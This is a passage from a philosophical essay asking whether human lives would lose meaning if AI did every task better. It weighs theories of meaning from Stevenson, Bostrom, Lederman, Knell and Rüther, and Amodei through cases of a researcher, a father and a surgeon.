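Danaher counts many kinds of valuable result, but Stevenson, in *Asymmetric Welfarism about Meaning in Life*, counts only effects on the welfare of others. On his theory, a life gains meaning by promoting or protecting their welfare and loses it by reducing their welfare, and how meaningful the life is depends on the balance. Stevenson thinks that loving what you do adds no meaning, and that people who believe otherwise are confusing meaning with fulfilment, which is a different good feature of a life.

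Stevenson's thesis isn't about AI, but it seems to imply that most people in the contented future have much less meaning than people do now. A nurse can't do much for patients who would recover just as well without her. In Stevenson's short version of the theory, a life has meaning only if others are better off because it took place. This seems to compare the world with the nurse to the world without her, and on that comparison, she and the researcher add almost nothing. One of his formulations even counts doing nothing for others against a life's meaning, as it does harming them. The father might lose meaning by insisting on bathing his daughter himself, since AI would do it slightly better.

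But people also affect one another's welfare through their relationships. If the cellist stopped coming on Sundays, the other players would lose a friend as well as a cellist. A hedonist might think a sufficiently charming machine could replace the friend, but a list theorist who counts friendship with a real person as part of welfare would disagree. On that view, people in the contented future could still do a lot for each other, and their lives would have some meaning even on Stevenson's theory.

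The theory also makes the loss easier to accept. If meaning comes from helping others, it is most available where many people are sick, poor or in danger. People in the contented future might miss this kind of meaning, as firefighters might miss fighting fires, but they would be wrong to want more of it, because that would mean wanting more people to need help.

### Telling serious gaps from trivial ones

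AI already chooses films and routes for people, and few of them feel that their lives have less meaning as a result. In *The Meaningfulness Gap in AI Ethics*, published on the Blog of the APA in 2025, Rüther proposed a way to sort serious losses from trivial ones. He says a meaningfulness gap arises when AI takes over a task that gives people meaning and they lose opportunities for meaning because of it.

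Rüther's method has four steps. The first is to identify the area of life and the kind of task, which may be thinking something through, doing it or achieving a result. The second is to ask what exactly people lose, which depends on whether meaning comes from experience, objective value or both. The third is to establish the scope of the loss by asking whether AI takes over all or part of the task, whether people can still overrule it, how many people lose out and for how long. The fourth is to weigh the loss against other values, such as safety, justice and welfare.

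Any gap is trivial when AI recommends a film, because choosing one is a small task and the viewer can ignore the recommendation. The researcher's case is harder because AI has taken over the work of finding cures from every researcher, completely and permanently. She has lost nothing if meaning depends only on how she experiences her work, but she may have lost a great deal if it depends on contributing to something of objective value. Even a great loss might be worth accepting, because her patients get well.

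Most of the disagreement in such cases is about the second step of Rüther's method, in which we consult the theories of meaning without a way to determine which of them is right. The method still helps us avoid two mistakes he warns about: treating every automated task as a catastrophe, and assuming that efficiency or enjoyment always matters more than meaning. It also helps us remember to check whether people have lost an opportunity. For example, AI could bathe the father's daughter, but he could still do it himself.

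### Achievements that spread or change

Scripter argues that the claim about achievement gaps is ambiguous. It could mean only that automation will remove some chances for achievement at work, which he accepts, or that people will have fewer chances for achievement overall. The second would be far more worrying, but he thinks nobody has shown it, because automation can also create such chances.

One of Scripter's examples is AI that diagnoses cancer. Specialists who spent years learning to recognise a dangerous growth lose some of their advantage. But a doctor in rural West Virginia can now save patients she would otherwise have lost, and diagnosis was only a means to that end. Scripter calls this "achievement spread". He expects it where the automated task serves some higher aim, the rest of the job remains difficult, and one person can succeed without making another worse off.

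He calls it an achievement swap when automation frees people for other tasks at which they can achieve something. An economist told him that statistical work 30 or 40 years ago involved many difficult calculations. Software now does most of them, and economists spend the time designing their models, which is still hard but more enjoyable. Similarly, bank tellers began to spend more time advising customers when cash machines arrived.

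Scripter admits that this has limits. He imagines a company that invents a technology that lets anyone cure any illness by touch. Healing might then take too little effort to be an achievement, however many lives it saved. He says AI won't make medicine that easy in the near or middle term. That is a fair reply to Danaher and Nyholm, who were writing about workplaces, but the contented future is at least as extreme as his example. People there have plenty of time for other tasks, but AI is better at those too.

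It is also unclear whether near-term swaps will be as good as the economist's. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares estimates of how easily machines could do various jobs with survey data on how satisfying and meaningful those jobs are. In the 2013 estimates, the jobs easiest to automate tended to be less satisfying and meaningful. The 2023 estimates don't show that pattern, and the jobs in which AI could take over tasks include teaching and therapy. The two sets of estimates come from different researchers, so some of the change may reflect their methods. Also, an AI system that could do a task hasn't necessarily replaced anyone. Ranjit, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, looked at individual tasks and similarly found that AI may be disproportionately able to do those that workers associate with happiness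 or a sense of agency.

Some of the losses that Danaher and Nyholm describe may be losses of control rather than achievement. They give the example of Amazon warehouse workers who collect items along a route chosen by an algorithm. Scripter doubts that choosing the route was ever much of an achievement. By Bradford's standard, moving heavy loads quickly for a whole shift could still be an achievement, since it is difficult and takes some competence. But the workers lack control, because a scanner directs them to their next stop and their managers can use it to track how fast they work. Scripter calls this lack of control an autonomy gap.

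The remedy depends on whether people lack achievement or freedom. A manager who thought the workers lacked achievement might hold contests and hand out prizes, but the workers would still have to obey the scanner. In the contented future, people can spend the day as they please, so any loss of meaning must have a cause other than a lack of freedom.

### Whether the link has to break

In 2017 Danaher himself didn't think the loss was inevitable. As Hauskeller reports, he proposed that people should merge with machines through brain-computer interfaces and other implants, so that they could go on producing valuable results themselves. By 2019, Danaher doubted this plan. He thought the technology might arrive too late or not at all, and that if it did work, it might pull people back into the world of work he wanted them to leave.

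Hauskeller thinks people don't need the implants and would gain little from them. He doubts that merging with a machine that processed information far better than he can would give him the kind of truths that make a life meaningful. He seems to dismiss the implants too quickly, since a historian whose implant let her read every surviving letter from a war might understand the war much better. It is less clear how much of that understanding would be her own achievement, given Metz's view that creative work is less meaningful if the ability to do it came from a pill.

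Hauskeller also argues that the usual harms of unemployment, such as lost income and respect, wouldn't occur if everyone were out of work and nobody were poor. He sees no evidence that rich people who never had to work find their lives less meaningful than others do, and he adds that most people adjust to retirement. He makes both comparisons again in *Should We Fear Technological Unemployment?* in Daily Philosophy.

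These comparisons are a good answer to anyone who thinks people need jobs, but a weaker one to Danaher, who wants people to be rid of jobs and worries about what comes next. Today, an heiress who funds a hospital or a retired teacher who looks after her grandchildren may do some good that nobody else would have done, but AI would leave them far fewer chances to do so.

Hauskeller also points out that meaning can't depend on solving humanity's most pressing problems, because then hardly anyone would have any. But Danaher's first step covers small results as well as great ones. A plumber who fixes a leak has brought about something of value, and AI would take over small jobs like this as well as large ones like curing cancer.

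Hauskeller does better when he challenges that first step directly. He says that a wonderful book written by someone else can make his own life more meaningful, as well as the author's, because he can read it. People also find meaning in landscapes they didn't design, and he sees no reason why they shouldn't find it in the achievements of machines. If he is right, bringing about valuable results is only one source of meaning, and people could lose it without losing the others.

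## The view that meaning would survive through appreciation, virtue and love

People admire, study and love many things they had no part in making, such as the book in Hauskeller's example, which somebody else wrote. Bostrom builds on this in *Deep Utopia* to explain how life in a solved world could still be meaningful. Knell and Rüther, who argued that automation creates a striving gap, use a similar idea to suggest how people could live well despite it.

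### Why loving the good might be enough

According to Hammerton, Bostrom concedes that people in a solved world would lack something crucial on Metz's theory, because they could no longer orient themselves towards the good in a way that produces value. But a virtuous person can also orient herself towards the good by loving and appreciating what is good around her, and a better world would give her more to love. Bostrom asks why that shouldn't be enough to make her life meaningful.

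He may have conceded too much, since Metz's theory also leaves room for learning and appreciation. But Metz doesn't think gladness alone gives a life meaning, so appreciation must involve more than being glad that AI has cured the sick.

Bostrom suggests in Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg, that people could also contemplate beauty, understand truths or admire goodness, and take pleasure in doing so. He compares this to the traditional idea of heaven, where contemplating God's perfect goodness brings people love and happiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes Thomas Aquinas's version of this idea, the beatific vision, among the historical answers to what makes a life matter.

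Nobody in heaven is needed, because God is already perfect and the blessed can't improve anything. Anyone who thinks the blessed would still have supremely meaningful lives accepts that people can have meaning without producing anything. But a believer might say that the meaning comes from God's love, and an atheist can't expect to find a substitute for that in the contented future.

Virtue is harder to fit into a solved world than appreciation. A painting is still beautiful when nobody is poor, but generosity requires someone who lacks something, and courage requires danger. People in the contented future would still quarrel and fall in love, so they would still need patience, honesty and forgiveness. They could also be brave in the sense that they would act bravely if they had to, though it would be hard for them to know whether they were.

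The philosopher Harvey Lederman, in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, thinks one job, becoming ourselves, is safe from machines. He sees a person's character, including their own kind of patience, modesty or humour, as something like a work of art. Deep redundancy would complicate this. *Book Review*, an essay about *Deep Utopia* on the blog Astral Codex Ten, asks how anyone could atone for their sins if neurotechnology could remove their sinfulness. The father who snaps at his daughter when he is tired could have his temper corrected overnight. His daughter would be better off, but he wouldn't have made himself more patient, and Lederman's idea was that people make themselves who they are.

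### Meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose

Bostrom develops these thoughts into a theory he calls "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose". According to a reader's review on Goodreads, the theory holds that a purpose is the meaning of a person's life if and only if it is encompassing for that person, the person has strong reason to embrace it, and this reason comes from a context of justification outside the person's "mundane existence".

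An encompassing purpose takes up a large part of a life, so finishing a jigsaw doesn't qualify. Understanding the inherited heart disease might be such a purpose for the researcher, because it determines what she reads, whom she talks to and how she spends her days.

Requiring a strong reason rules out purposes that people merely happen to have. In Wolf's example, a woman's world revolves around her goldfish. She has an encompassing purpose, but probably not a strong enough reason to give it so much of her life. Unlike Wolf, Bostrom doesn't mention love or fulfilment here, and his condition concerns what a person has reason to do rather than how she feels about it.

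The last condition explains the word "transcendental". The reason has to come from beyond everyday concerns such as comfort, money or having something to do. A purpose assigned by God would meet this condition, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the most influential God-centred theory is that meaning consists in fulfilling such a purpose. Bostrom's definition doesn't mention God, though, so an ideal such as truth, or a tradition that began long before the person was born, could presumably also provide the reason.

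None of the three conditions requires a person to produce anything, so producing good things would be only one way to have a meaningful life. Someone's purpose could be to understand the universe, to worship, or to love a few people well, and they could pursue any of these even if AI produced everything people need.

The theory is hard to apply to the father. Raising his daughter is an encompassing purpose that he has strong reason to embrace, but much of it, such as bathing a four-year-old, is mundane. If "mundane existence" includes family life, the theory excludes one of the most widely accepted sources of meaning. A more sensible reading limits the phrase to his own comfort and convenience, so that his daughter's good lies outside it. The beauty of the music gives the cellist a reason from outside her everyday concerns, but playing in a quartet on Sundays and practising a little in the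 mornings may not be encompassing. Many good lives contain several moderate loves and no dominant one. Bostrom defines *the* meaning of a life, and a life without a single overall meaning could presumably still have a good deal of meaning in it.

Bostrom's use of "purpose" raises a further difficulty. He told Greenberg that a purpose, in the sense people fear losing, is something worthwhile that takes effort over time and draws on different abilities. Looking at a beautiful painting for a minute doesn't qualify. If the theory uses the word the same way, appreciation can be the meaning of someone's life only if they have to work at it.

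### Whether subtle reasons can be strong ones

People in a solved world would need strong reasons to embrace their purposes, and they could no longer find them in curing diseases or ending poverty. Bostrom thinks other reasons would become apparent, such as honouring one's ancestors, upholding traditions and giving a beautiful shape to one's life and relationships. He calls these "quiet values" and says urgent needs keep us from noticing them now, just as daylight hides the stars.

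Some of these reasons require people to act in person. Bostrom points out that a community that built robots to perform its rituals wouldn't have continued its traditions. *Book Review* adds that nobody can have a robot fast for them on Yom Kippur, and that if a grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, only they can fulfil her wish.

These are real reasons, but they may not be strong enough for Bostrom's theory. A weak reason can be enough to act on when nothing urgent competes with it. A retired accountant may be right to spend far more time on family history than she did when she had small children and a job, but that doesn't mean family history now matters more. Another Goodreads reader remarks that wasted motion is still wasted motion, raising a similar doubt about Bostrom's suggestion that people should become more sensitive to subtle values.

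Bostrom could say that some of these reasons were always strong, as a devout person already believes about worship. *Book Review* raises the concern that superintelligence might spoil even worship by establishing which religion, if any, is true. If one were, going to church might come to feel like a routine obligation, like doing one's taxes. That seems too pessimistic, since certainty that God existed would surely give a believer more reason to worship.

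### A possible theory and a defended one

Hammerton thinks Bostrom's theory deserves consideration alongside others, though he doesn't find it groundbreaking. His main criticism is that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend it against rival theories. Bostrom has shown that at least one plausible theory allows highly meaningful lives in a solved world. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks redundancy and meaning are obviously incompatible, but it does little to answer Danaher, who can agree that the theory is possible and still think meaning depends on results. Hammerton suggests Bostrom might reply that he never intended to explore technical questions about value in depth. Bostrom similarly told Greenberg that he wrote the book to help readers think about the future, not to argue for a thesis. That aim is reasonable, but it leaves his disagreement with Danaher unresolved.

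Agatonović (2025) objects that Bostrom overlooks an intrinsic connection between work and meaning. The objection depends on what counts as work. If work means paid or necessary labour, the connection can't hold for all meaning, because friendship gives life meaning and is neither. If work includes every activity that takes effort, people in the contented future still do plenty of it.

Bostrom's case would be stronger with an example of something that produces nothing, benefits nobody else and still seems meaningful. Suppose a widower with a year to live decides to learn Greek so he can read Homer. He works at it every day, gets through most of the *Odyssey* and tells nobody. It would be strange to call the year meaningless. Danaher could say that the man produced an understanding of Homer in his own mind, but then people in the contented future could produce valuable results of that kind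 too, and the severance problem would be much less serious.

### Knell and Rüther's proposal

Knell and Rüther think meaning comes from the good, the true and the beautiful, and they look for a way to pursue each after automation. They reject Danaher's retreat into games because, as he says himself, the stakes would be trivial. They also want to avoid merging people with machines.

For the good, they propose more caring and teaching work. A highly automated society would be rich enough to employ many more people to nurse the sick, look after children and the elderly, teach, and provide therapy. Governments could share this work out as "mini-jobs", so that everyone had the chance to train for it and do a little. People would have much more free time than now but would still spend part of the week helping others.

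Knell and Rüther don't expect most people to find meaning by doing research or making art. If most people became researchers, nobody could keep up with the papers in their own field, and the search for truth would suffer. If most people became artists, there would be far more art than anyone wanted to look at. So they suggest that people can also find meaning by taking in what others have discovered or created, for example by studying a science, reading great novels or listening closely to a concert. They call this passive-receptive meaning.

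They give three arguments for it. First, most of us already think that studying a subject is meaningful, and not only as a means to a job. Second, they suspect that modern Western culture, influenced by Protestant ethics, has overvalued striving, and that Aristotle's ideal of a contemplative life could correct this. Third, understanding a difficult theory or a symphony requires active engagement.

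The second argument might explain why we would overvalue striving, but it doesn't show that we do. People raised on Aristotle might likewise overvalue contemplation. The third argument is the most convincing, though it makes "passive" a misleading word.

Knell and Rüther leave open whether understanding a great work gives as much meaning as creating one. They also accept that people with little interest in caring for others, science or art would have less meaning in their lives. Better education would help some of these people, but probably not all. For example, a man who has happily repaired boats all his life might not want to give up that work for a mini-job and a course on the novel.

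### If people accept care from machines

The proposal about caring work assumes that AI can't become conscious and therefore can't feel genuine empathy, which is why Knell and Rüther think people will remain irreplaceable in such jobs. In the contented future, AI is better than people at all the practical tasks of caring, such as noticing early symptoms and staying patient at three in the morning. So human carers would be needed only if patients also needed someone who really felt for them.

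Even if AI never feels anything, patients might stop minding. Greenberg told Bostrom that an AI's lack of inner experience would take much of the meaning out of talking to it. Bostrom replied that people might forget the question after a while. He pointed out that some philosophers believe nobody is conscious, yet they seem to live normally. He also wondered whether a generation that grew up with AI companions might see their elders' preference for real people as a hang-up.

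If that happened, Knell and Rüther's mini-jobs would lose much of their point. A nurse doesn't do a patient much good by sitting with him when he would rather have the machine. He may be mistaken, since someone who feels loved by a thing that feels nothing is missing something, even if he is content. But a government that paid people to provide care patients didn't want would be creating what Graeber called bullshit jobs, and the carers would probably realize that their work was pointless.

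If Knell and Rüther are wrong and AI can feel, even a patient who insisted on real sympathy could get it from a machine. Either way, fewer people would need human carers, so there would be less of this work to share, though some would remain as long as some patients still wanted a person. This wouldn't affect what people get from studying science or listening to music, because that part of the proposal doesn't depend on anyone needing their help.

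### Love and friendship

Love and friendship look like safer sources of meaning than almost anything else in a contented future run by AI, because they depend on particular people. A patient who wants a good nurse will usually accept any good nurse, but someone who misses her brother won't accept a substitute, and AI can't give her a visit from him unless he takes part.

AI could still take over some of what friends do for each other. Greenberg mentioned a friend who would still rather discuss her problems with him than with an AI, but who no longer felt that way about all her friends. Bostrom agreed that if AI became better company, people would lose one way of being useful to others. But there is more to a friendship than usefulness. Someone who gets better advice from a machine can still want to tell an old friend what happened, because she wants that friend to know.

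Lederman makes a similar point about families. He says that people could still love each other even if loving parents left much of childcare to robots. He also doubts that all caring work is like curing a disease. Many of the needs that family and friends meet are small, and the value of helping one another might outweigh the fact that a robot would do it better.

Existing relationships are probably safer from AI than future ones. Once the cellist has played with the same three people for years, nobody else can take their place. But when she first moved to town, she could have befriended other people instead, or a machine that was funnier and always available. Friendships start between people who are still replaceable to each other, and many start because someone needs a lift, a babysitter or a second violin. If AI meets all such needs, people might make fewer friends, even though the friends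 they had would be as irreplaceable as ever.

### How active appreciation can be

Because Wolf requires active engagement, a life spent admiring what AI has made might fail her test even if all of it deserved admiration.

But appreciation can be more or less active. One man has a late Beethoven quartet on while he washes up, and thinks it lovely. Another listens to it every evening for a month, until he can hear how a phrase from the opening returns in the finale. A third learns to read the score, argues with his friends about the slow movement and persuades them to come to a performance. The first probably fails Wolf's test. The second seems to pass, and the third clearly does, since he honours and promotes the music. The widower who learned Greek would also pass.

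It matters, then, how much effort appreciation would still take. *Book Review* describes hypothetical technology that gives people the critical refinement of the literary critic Harold Bloom, or lets them appreciate art as far beyond ours as Shakespeare is beyond a tree frog. Bostrom thinks a solved world would make it easier to appreciate the good, and such technology would do that. But the easier appreciation becomes, the less of it a person has to do for herself, and on Wolf's view that could make it less meaningful.

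I think the conflict is milder than it looks.

Even with his refinement, Bloom still had to read the books. Technology could spare someone the years of training, but she would still have to pay attention, make comparisons and reach her own judgement, unless the technology implanted the finished judgement too.

### Achievements that nobody can follow

Appreciation also requires some understanding, and people may be unable to understand AI's best work. Lederman takes this fear from the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who worries that people will understand a superintelligence, even a kindly one, no better than cockroaches understand people. Lederman says that he works in a little backwater of human thought and can't follow all the details of what the leading figures do. But he understands enough to feel part of a joint effort to advance knowledge, create art and improve the world. He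 doubts that he could feel part of whatever AI was doing.

Lederman has two worries, one about understanding and the other about belonging. The first is less serious than his comparison with cockroaches suggests. Nobody can explain anything to a cockroach, but people can learn a great deal from a good teacher, and AI could be a very good one. Many people who can't do the mathematics of general relativity still grasp that mass curves space and time, and are right to find it wonderful. AI could also make art for human audiences. Lederman expects it to surpass us in almost every aesthetic quality we now enjoy, but that would be no use to us if we couldn't perceive the difference. People could also still enjoy existing works, such as those of Homer and Beethoven.

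Some truths may have no explanation short or simple enough for a human to understand. People could still be in awe of them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia mentions philosophers who think that something beyond description could give life meaning. But if a person can't follow a theory, she would feel the same awe if it were nonsense. She would be trusting AI's word that the theory was worth admiring rather than appreciating it herself.

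Lederman thinks that understanding some truths, such as those about the nature of our existence, is good in itself even if a machine understood them first. On that view, the researcher loses little of value as long as AI can explain the heart disease to her. Lederman admits that this doesn't console him much, because he was trained to produce knowledge, not just to acquire it. He suspects that a future culture will rightly revise his values.

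Explanations don't help as much with belonging. A student can fully understand a discovery and still feel that it has nothing to do with her. People who contributed nothing to the Moon landing could be proud of it because other humans did it, but they might not be proud of what machines do, even machines that people originally built. But people also belong to much smaller projects. The cellist had no part in the great musical achievements of her time, but she belongs to a quartet that can nearly play the piece it has been rehearsing since spring, and she understands exactly what the other three are trying to do.

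## Does an activity need to make a difference to be meaningful?

The cellist belongs to her quartet because she plays in it. Whether her playing causes anything that wouldn't have happened anyway is a separate question. People who argue about redundancy often treat three different requirements as one.

The strictest requirement for meaning is that the activity makes a counterfactual difference, so that the world is better than it would have been if the person hadn't acted. A weaker requirement is causation, which means that the person brought about the valuable result, even if somebody else was about to do the same. A third requirement, participation, is only that the person stands in the right relation to something valuable, for instance by understanding it, performing it or looking after it.

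An alto in a choir of eighty causes part of the sound and participates in the music, but nobody in the audience would notice if she stayed home. In Susan Wolf's version of the myth, Sisyphus scares off vultures without knowing it. He causes a benefit and makes a difference, but he doesn't participate in anything he cares about.

### A cure that saves 1,000 people a day

Suppose a researcher finds a cure for a disease that kills 1,000 people a day, and the cure reaches every patient immediately. AI was working on the same disease. The table covers the first ten years after the cure arrives, and the only thing that varies is the date when AI finds the cure or would have found it.

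| When AI gets there | Lives saved by her cure | Extra deaths if she had done nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A year after her | 3,650,000 | 365,000 |
| A day after her | 3,650,000 | 1,000 |
| A minute after her | 3,650,000 | about 0.7 |
| A minute before her | 0 | 0 |

In the first three rows, the patients recover because of the cure she found. She saved them, even though AI would have saved most of them without her. Similarly, if two children throw stones at a bottle and the first stone smashes it, the first child broke the bottle, although the second stone would have broken it a moment later.

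The counterfactual difference shrinks from 365,000 lives to less than one. In the second row, her one-day lead accounts for only a tiny share of the lives her cure saves, but that share is still 1,000 people, probably more than most doctors save in a career. If meaning depends on the size of the difference, people could fall far behind AI in most respects and still lead very meaningful lives, as long as they were sometimes slightly ahead, which they never are in the contented future.

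*Consequentialism about Meaning in Life* (Bramble 2015) gives the clearest theory of this kind. On this theory, a life is meaningful at a given time if it would be good in some way for the person to survive then, and meaningful as a whole if the world was or will be better in some way because the person existed. The words "in some way" make this a lenient test. Even the researcher with a one-minute lead passes. If the words are taken literally, anyone who enjoys life passes too, because a world with one more happy person is better in some way. A defender of such a theory could conclude that people in the contented future lose meaning only by leaving out a person's own happiness, as Stevenson does by counting only the welfare of others.

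Causation has its own problem, which the last two rows show. If AI finds the cure two minutes sooner, the number of lives the researcher saves drops from 3.65 million to zero, although the world is hardly any different. It sometimes seems right that two minutes can matter this much to the meaning of a life, since a lifeguard who reaches a drowning child two minutes too late hasn't rescued anyone. It is harder to accept when the researcher has done twenty years of work in both cases.

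Participation is the same in all four rows, at least if the researcher doesn't know what AI is doing. She understands the disease equally well and puts as much of herself into the work. If she learns that AI already has the cure, the striving gap arises because she can no longer try to find a cure for patients who lack one. She can still try to understand why the cure works.

### Fleming and the alien

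Lederman grew up thinking of discoveries as the grand prizes of life, and being first mattered greatly to him. He recalls the explorer Robert Falcon Scott, who reached the South Pole in January 1912 and was devastated to find the flag Roald Amundsen had left there a month earlier. There is only one first visit to the Pole, and perhaps only one first proof of a theorem. If AI makes all the remaining discoveries first, people can no longer lead lives of discovery.

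Lederman now thinks that a discovery matters because of what it brings about, not because it came first. What it brings about may be the discoverer's joy, the understanding itself or the solution to a practical problem. He argues that if we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we wouldn't think Fleming's life was any worse, because Fleming relieved an enormous amount of human suffering and the alien relieved none of it.

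The researcher can take some comfort from this. If AI had worked out her results last year but the results had never been released, she would lose nothing important by coming second. In the contented future, however, AI's cures are released. Fleming came second to the alien, but he still caused the recoveries, and without him people would have gone on dying for longer. The researcher's work causes no recoveries, so judged by its effects, it gives her only joy and understanding. The comparison with Fleming therefore helps her case if she wanted to understand the disease, but weakens it if she wanted to cure it.

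A small change to the story separates causing a recovery from making a difference. Suppose the alien had landed with enough penicillin for everyone a week after Fleming's penicillin reached its first patients. Fleming then made only a week's difference. It would still be odd to tell a woman his drug had cured that she owed him nothing because a ship was coming. If the ship had landed a week before Fleming's drug was ready, he would have saved nobody. People might admire his work just as much, but no patient would have reason to thank him for a recovery.

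Although Lederman gives up on priority, he thinks service, or work that meets other people's significant needs and wants, is clearly good in itself. He expects it to disappear when machines meet all the important needs, and says everyone should agree that this would be some loss. But he thinks other goods would more than make up for it, and finds it narcissistic to regret the end of other people's suffering because you lose the chance to be a hero.

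Service might not disappear, since people could still meet one another's needs, as the woman who cooks her family's dinner does. It would disappear only if service required meeting a need that nobody else would have met. Lederman's phrase "needed work" suggests that he means this stricter idea, but his Fleming case doesn't support it over the looser one, because Fleming met a need that nobody else was meeting, which counts as service on either idea.

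### The surgeon whom a colleague could replace

People can already replace one another in most jobs. If a surgeon who removes a burst appendix had been on holiday, a colleague would have operated, and the patient would have done about as well. The same is true of most of her patients. Hardly anyone concludes that her work is meaningless, so perhaps it wouldn't become meaningless if AI could replace her too.

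One reply is that her colleague has patients of his own. Suppose they each do ten operations a week. If she leaves, he can take over her urgent cases only by postponing some of his. The hospital can hire another surgeon, but that leaves a vacancy at another hospital. The health service still has one surgeon fewer and does about ten fewer operations a week, so some patients wait longer. She therefore does make a difference, mostly to people she never meets.

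This chain doesn't start when AI replaces the surgeon. If another copy of the software can run another surgical robot at almost no cost, it can take over all her operations without making patients elsewhere wait. The comparison with today's replaceable surgeon therefore doesn't prove that work can be meaningful without making a counterfactual difference, because today's surgeon does make one.

But the reply implies, oddly, that her work gets its meaning from the strangers in other towns who got earlier appointments because of her, not from the patient whose appendix she took out. Few surgeons would say that this is what makes their work worthwhile. They seem to care about something closer to causation, that a person was in danger and they operated. A defender of the stricter view could say that surgeons can think this way only because they know the health service is short of surgeons. That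 may be right, and it would explain why a surgeon might feel differently about the same operation if a robot that could do it were standing idle next to her.

Interviews with eight healthcare workers in *AI in the Workplace* (2026) give a little evidence about what medical staff expect. All eight found their present jobs meaningful. Seven thought the work would stay meaningful because they would still be treating human beings and would still be responsible for another person's life. The eighth feared that if AI both diagnosed patients and prescribed their medicine, there would be "no place for me". He may have agreed with the others about what makes work meaningful, but he pictured a future in which he had no part in the treatment, while they expected to keep theirs.

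Counterfactual difference is still the right thing to measure for some purposes. *The Three Axes of Success* (2026), a framework for choosing a career, borrows its definition of impact from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which defines it as the additional good a person does compared with the next-best use of their time and skills. A student deciding between surgery and public health has good reason to ask what would happen without her in each field. The framework calls this quantity "Meaning", though the term isn't meant to measure a sense of purpose, existential meaning or fulfilment. That distinction seems wise. What would otherwise happen matters when someone is deciding what to do, but it doesn't follow that a retired surgeon looking back on her career should subtract everything her colleagues could have done.

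### Being useful without being the best

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that it is very likely a mistake to think a task is meaningless simply because AI could do it better. He pointed out that most people aren't the best in the world at anything, and that this doesn't seem to bother them much.

Amodei is surely right that meaning doesn't require being the best. But a mediocre plumber has plenty to do, because the best plumbers can't take every job. Amodei grants that people today can contribute through comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, since each hour she spent typing would take an hour away from her legal work. Amodei expects comparative advantage to keep people useful for a time even if AI becomes better at everything, provided that AI remains expensive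 or inefficient at some tasks. In the long run, he thinks AI will become so cheap and so broadly effective that this no longer applies.

After that point, people wouldn't be the best, and unlike today's plumber, they wouldn't be needed to fill in for the best. So Amodei's observation about the present addresses the worry that AI would destroy meaning by being better than people, but not the worry that it would do so by making them unnecessary. The observation works well for things he does for pleasure, such as swimming and cycling up mountains, because nobody ever needed him to do them.

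In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei repeats that purpose doesn't depend on being the best at something, and says people can find it in stories and projects they love. He calls finding purpose a matter of attitude. He also says society has to stop tying self-worth and meaning to producing economic value, and might handle that transition badly.

Breaking the link between economic value and self-worth, as Amodei suggests, would help a redundant bookkeeper who thinks less of herself because nobody will pay her. But a man who nurses his dying mother at home is already unpaid, and the loss he might face in a contented future run by AI is that she no longer needs him. If meaning depends on what people cause, a change of attitude can't make up for that loss. It could change people's sense of meaning without making their lives more meaningful. Amodei's better argument is that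 meaning comes mostly from human relationships. Whether AI would make those redundant depends on what people do for each other in them.

### The robot parent

Bostrom's imagined robot parent is a harder case than the robot surgeon, because the human parent leaves the child slightly worse off. When the father gives his daughter her bath, he is less patient than the AI would have been. As Lederman reads Bostrom, a parent who would snap at a child when the robot wouldn't is being selfish if he gets in its way.

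Arena Magazine's review of *Deep Utopia* describes an AI nanny that is "flawed in all the right ways". A parent's faults might teach a child to live with other people's moods, but this nanny would also supply whatever bad moods she needed to learn that.

The charge of selfishness assumes that parents owe their children the best care available, and people don't hold parents to that standard now. Nobody thinks a father wrongs his daughter by reading to her in a monotone when he could play her a recording by a trained actor. In a podcast with Luisa Rodriguez, Rob Wiblin describes asking people about hiring a "supernanny", someone who is much better at playing with a child than the parent is, and whom the child finds more enriching and more fun. They report that answers ranged from good parenting to very bad parenting, with about half on each side. The question was informal and about a human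 nanny, but people wouldn't have split like that if they all thought the child's enjoyment settled the matter.

The charge is much more convincing when more is at stake. If the daughter had pneumonia and her father kept the medical AI away because he wanted to be the one who made her better, he would be putting his own wish for meaning ahead of her life. A slightly worse bath is far less serious, but childhood contains several thousand baths and bedtimes, and small harms can add up. If a few sharp words a week would leave her a noticeably more anxious adult, he ought to let AI do more. If they would have no lasting effect that she would ever care about, it is hard to see what she could complain of, and she has benefited from having her father there.

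His motive also matters. A father who insists on bathing a reluctant child because he needs to feel needed is using her, at least a little, but he isn't using her if he comes because she called for him.

### Wanting help from one person in particular

Bostrom argues in his Clearer Thinking interview that people could still have real purposes when machines can do everything. Suppose A wants B's preferences to be satisfied, and B wants A to do a certain thing himself. A can then get what he wants only by doing it. For example, if a daughter wants her father to read to her, a perfect reading by AI doesn't give her what she wants.

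If that is right, the father passes even the strictest test. Without him, his daughter would have gone without something she wanted, so he makes a counterfactual difference that no improvement in AI can reduce. The researcher can't use the same argument. She can describe her aim as finding the cure herself, but the patients on the ward aren't hoping for the cure to come from her in particular, whereas the daughter wants the help to come from her father.

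Spencer Greenberg, the interviewer, gives the example of a friend asked to give a wedding speech. The couple want to hear what he thinks of them, so if he had AI write the speech with no effort of his own, he would not have done what they asked, even if the speech made the guests laugh and cry.

Bostrom goes further and suggests that people could give one another purposes deliberately. You could come to want your friend to do something, so that she has a real reason to do it. This seems less promising. Suppose a man makes himself long for a retired cook's soup only to give her something to do. He tells her he wants it, and she makes it only because he does. If she found out why he wanted it, she would probably feel that he was humouring her. Bostrom admits that his bare example is "a bit hokey", but thinks subtler versions are common, and the wedding speech is one of them. The speech works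 better than the soup because the couple want it for a reason unrelated to keeping their friend occupied.

People would also have very unequal shares of this kind of purpose. An engineer who keeps a town's water clean may have few friends and no family, yet thousands of people depend on him every day. They want clean water and don't care who provides it. Once AI provides it, he loses that source of purpose, and Bostrom's argument doesn't show how he could replace it. Even parents might not have enough. Calum Chace notes in a review of *Deep Utopia* that parenting couldn't take up enough of a very long life to give it purpose. The father's daughter will want him at bedtime for a few more years and may later want his company now and then, but he might live for centuries.

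### What each theory would have to show

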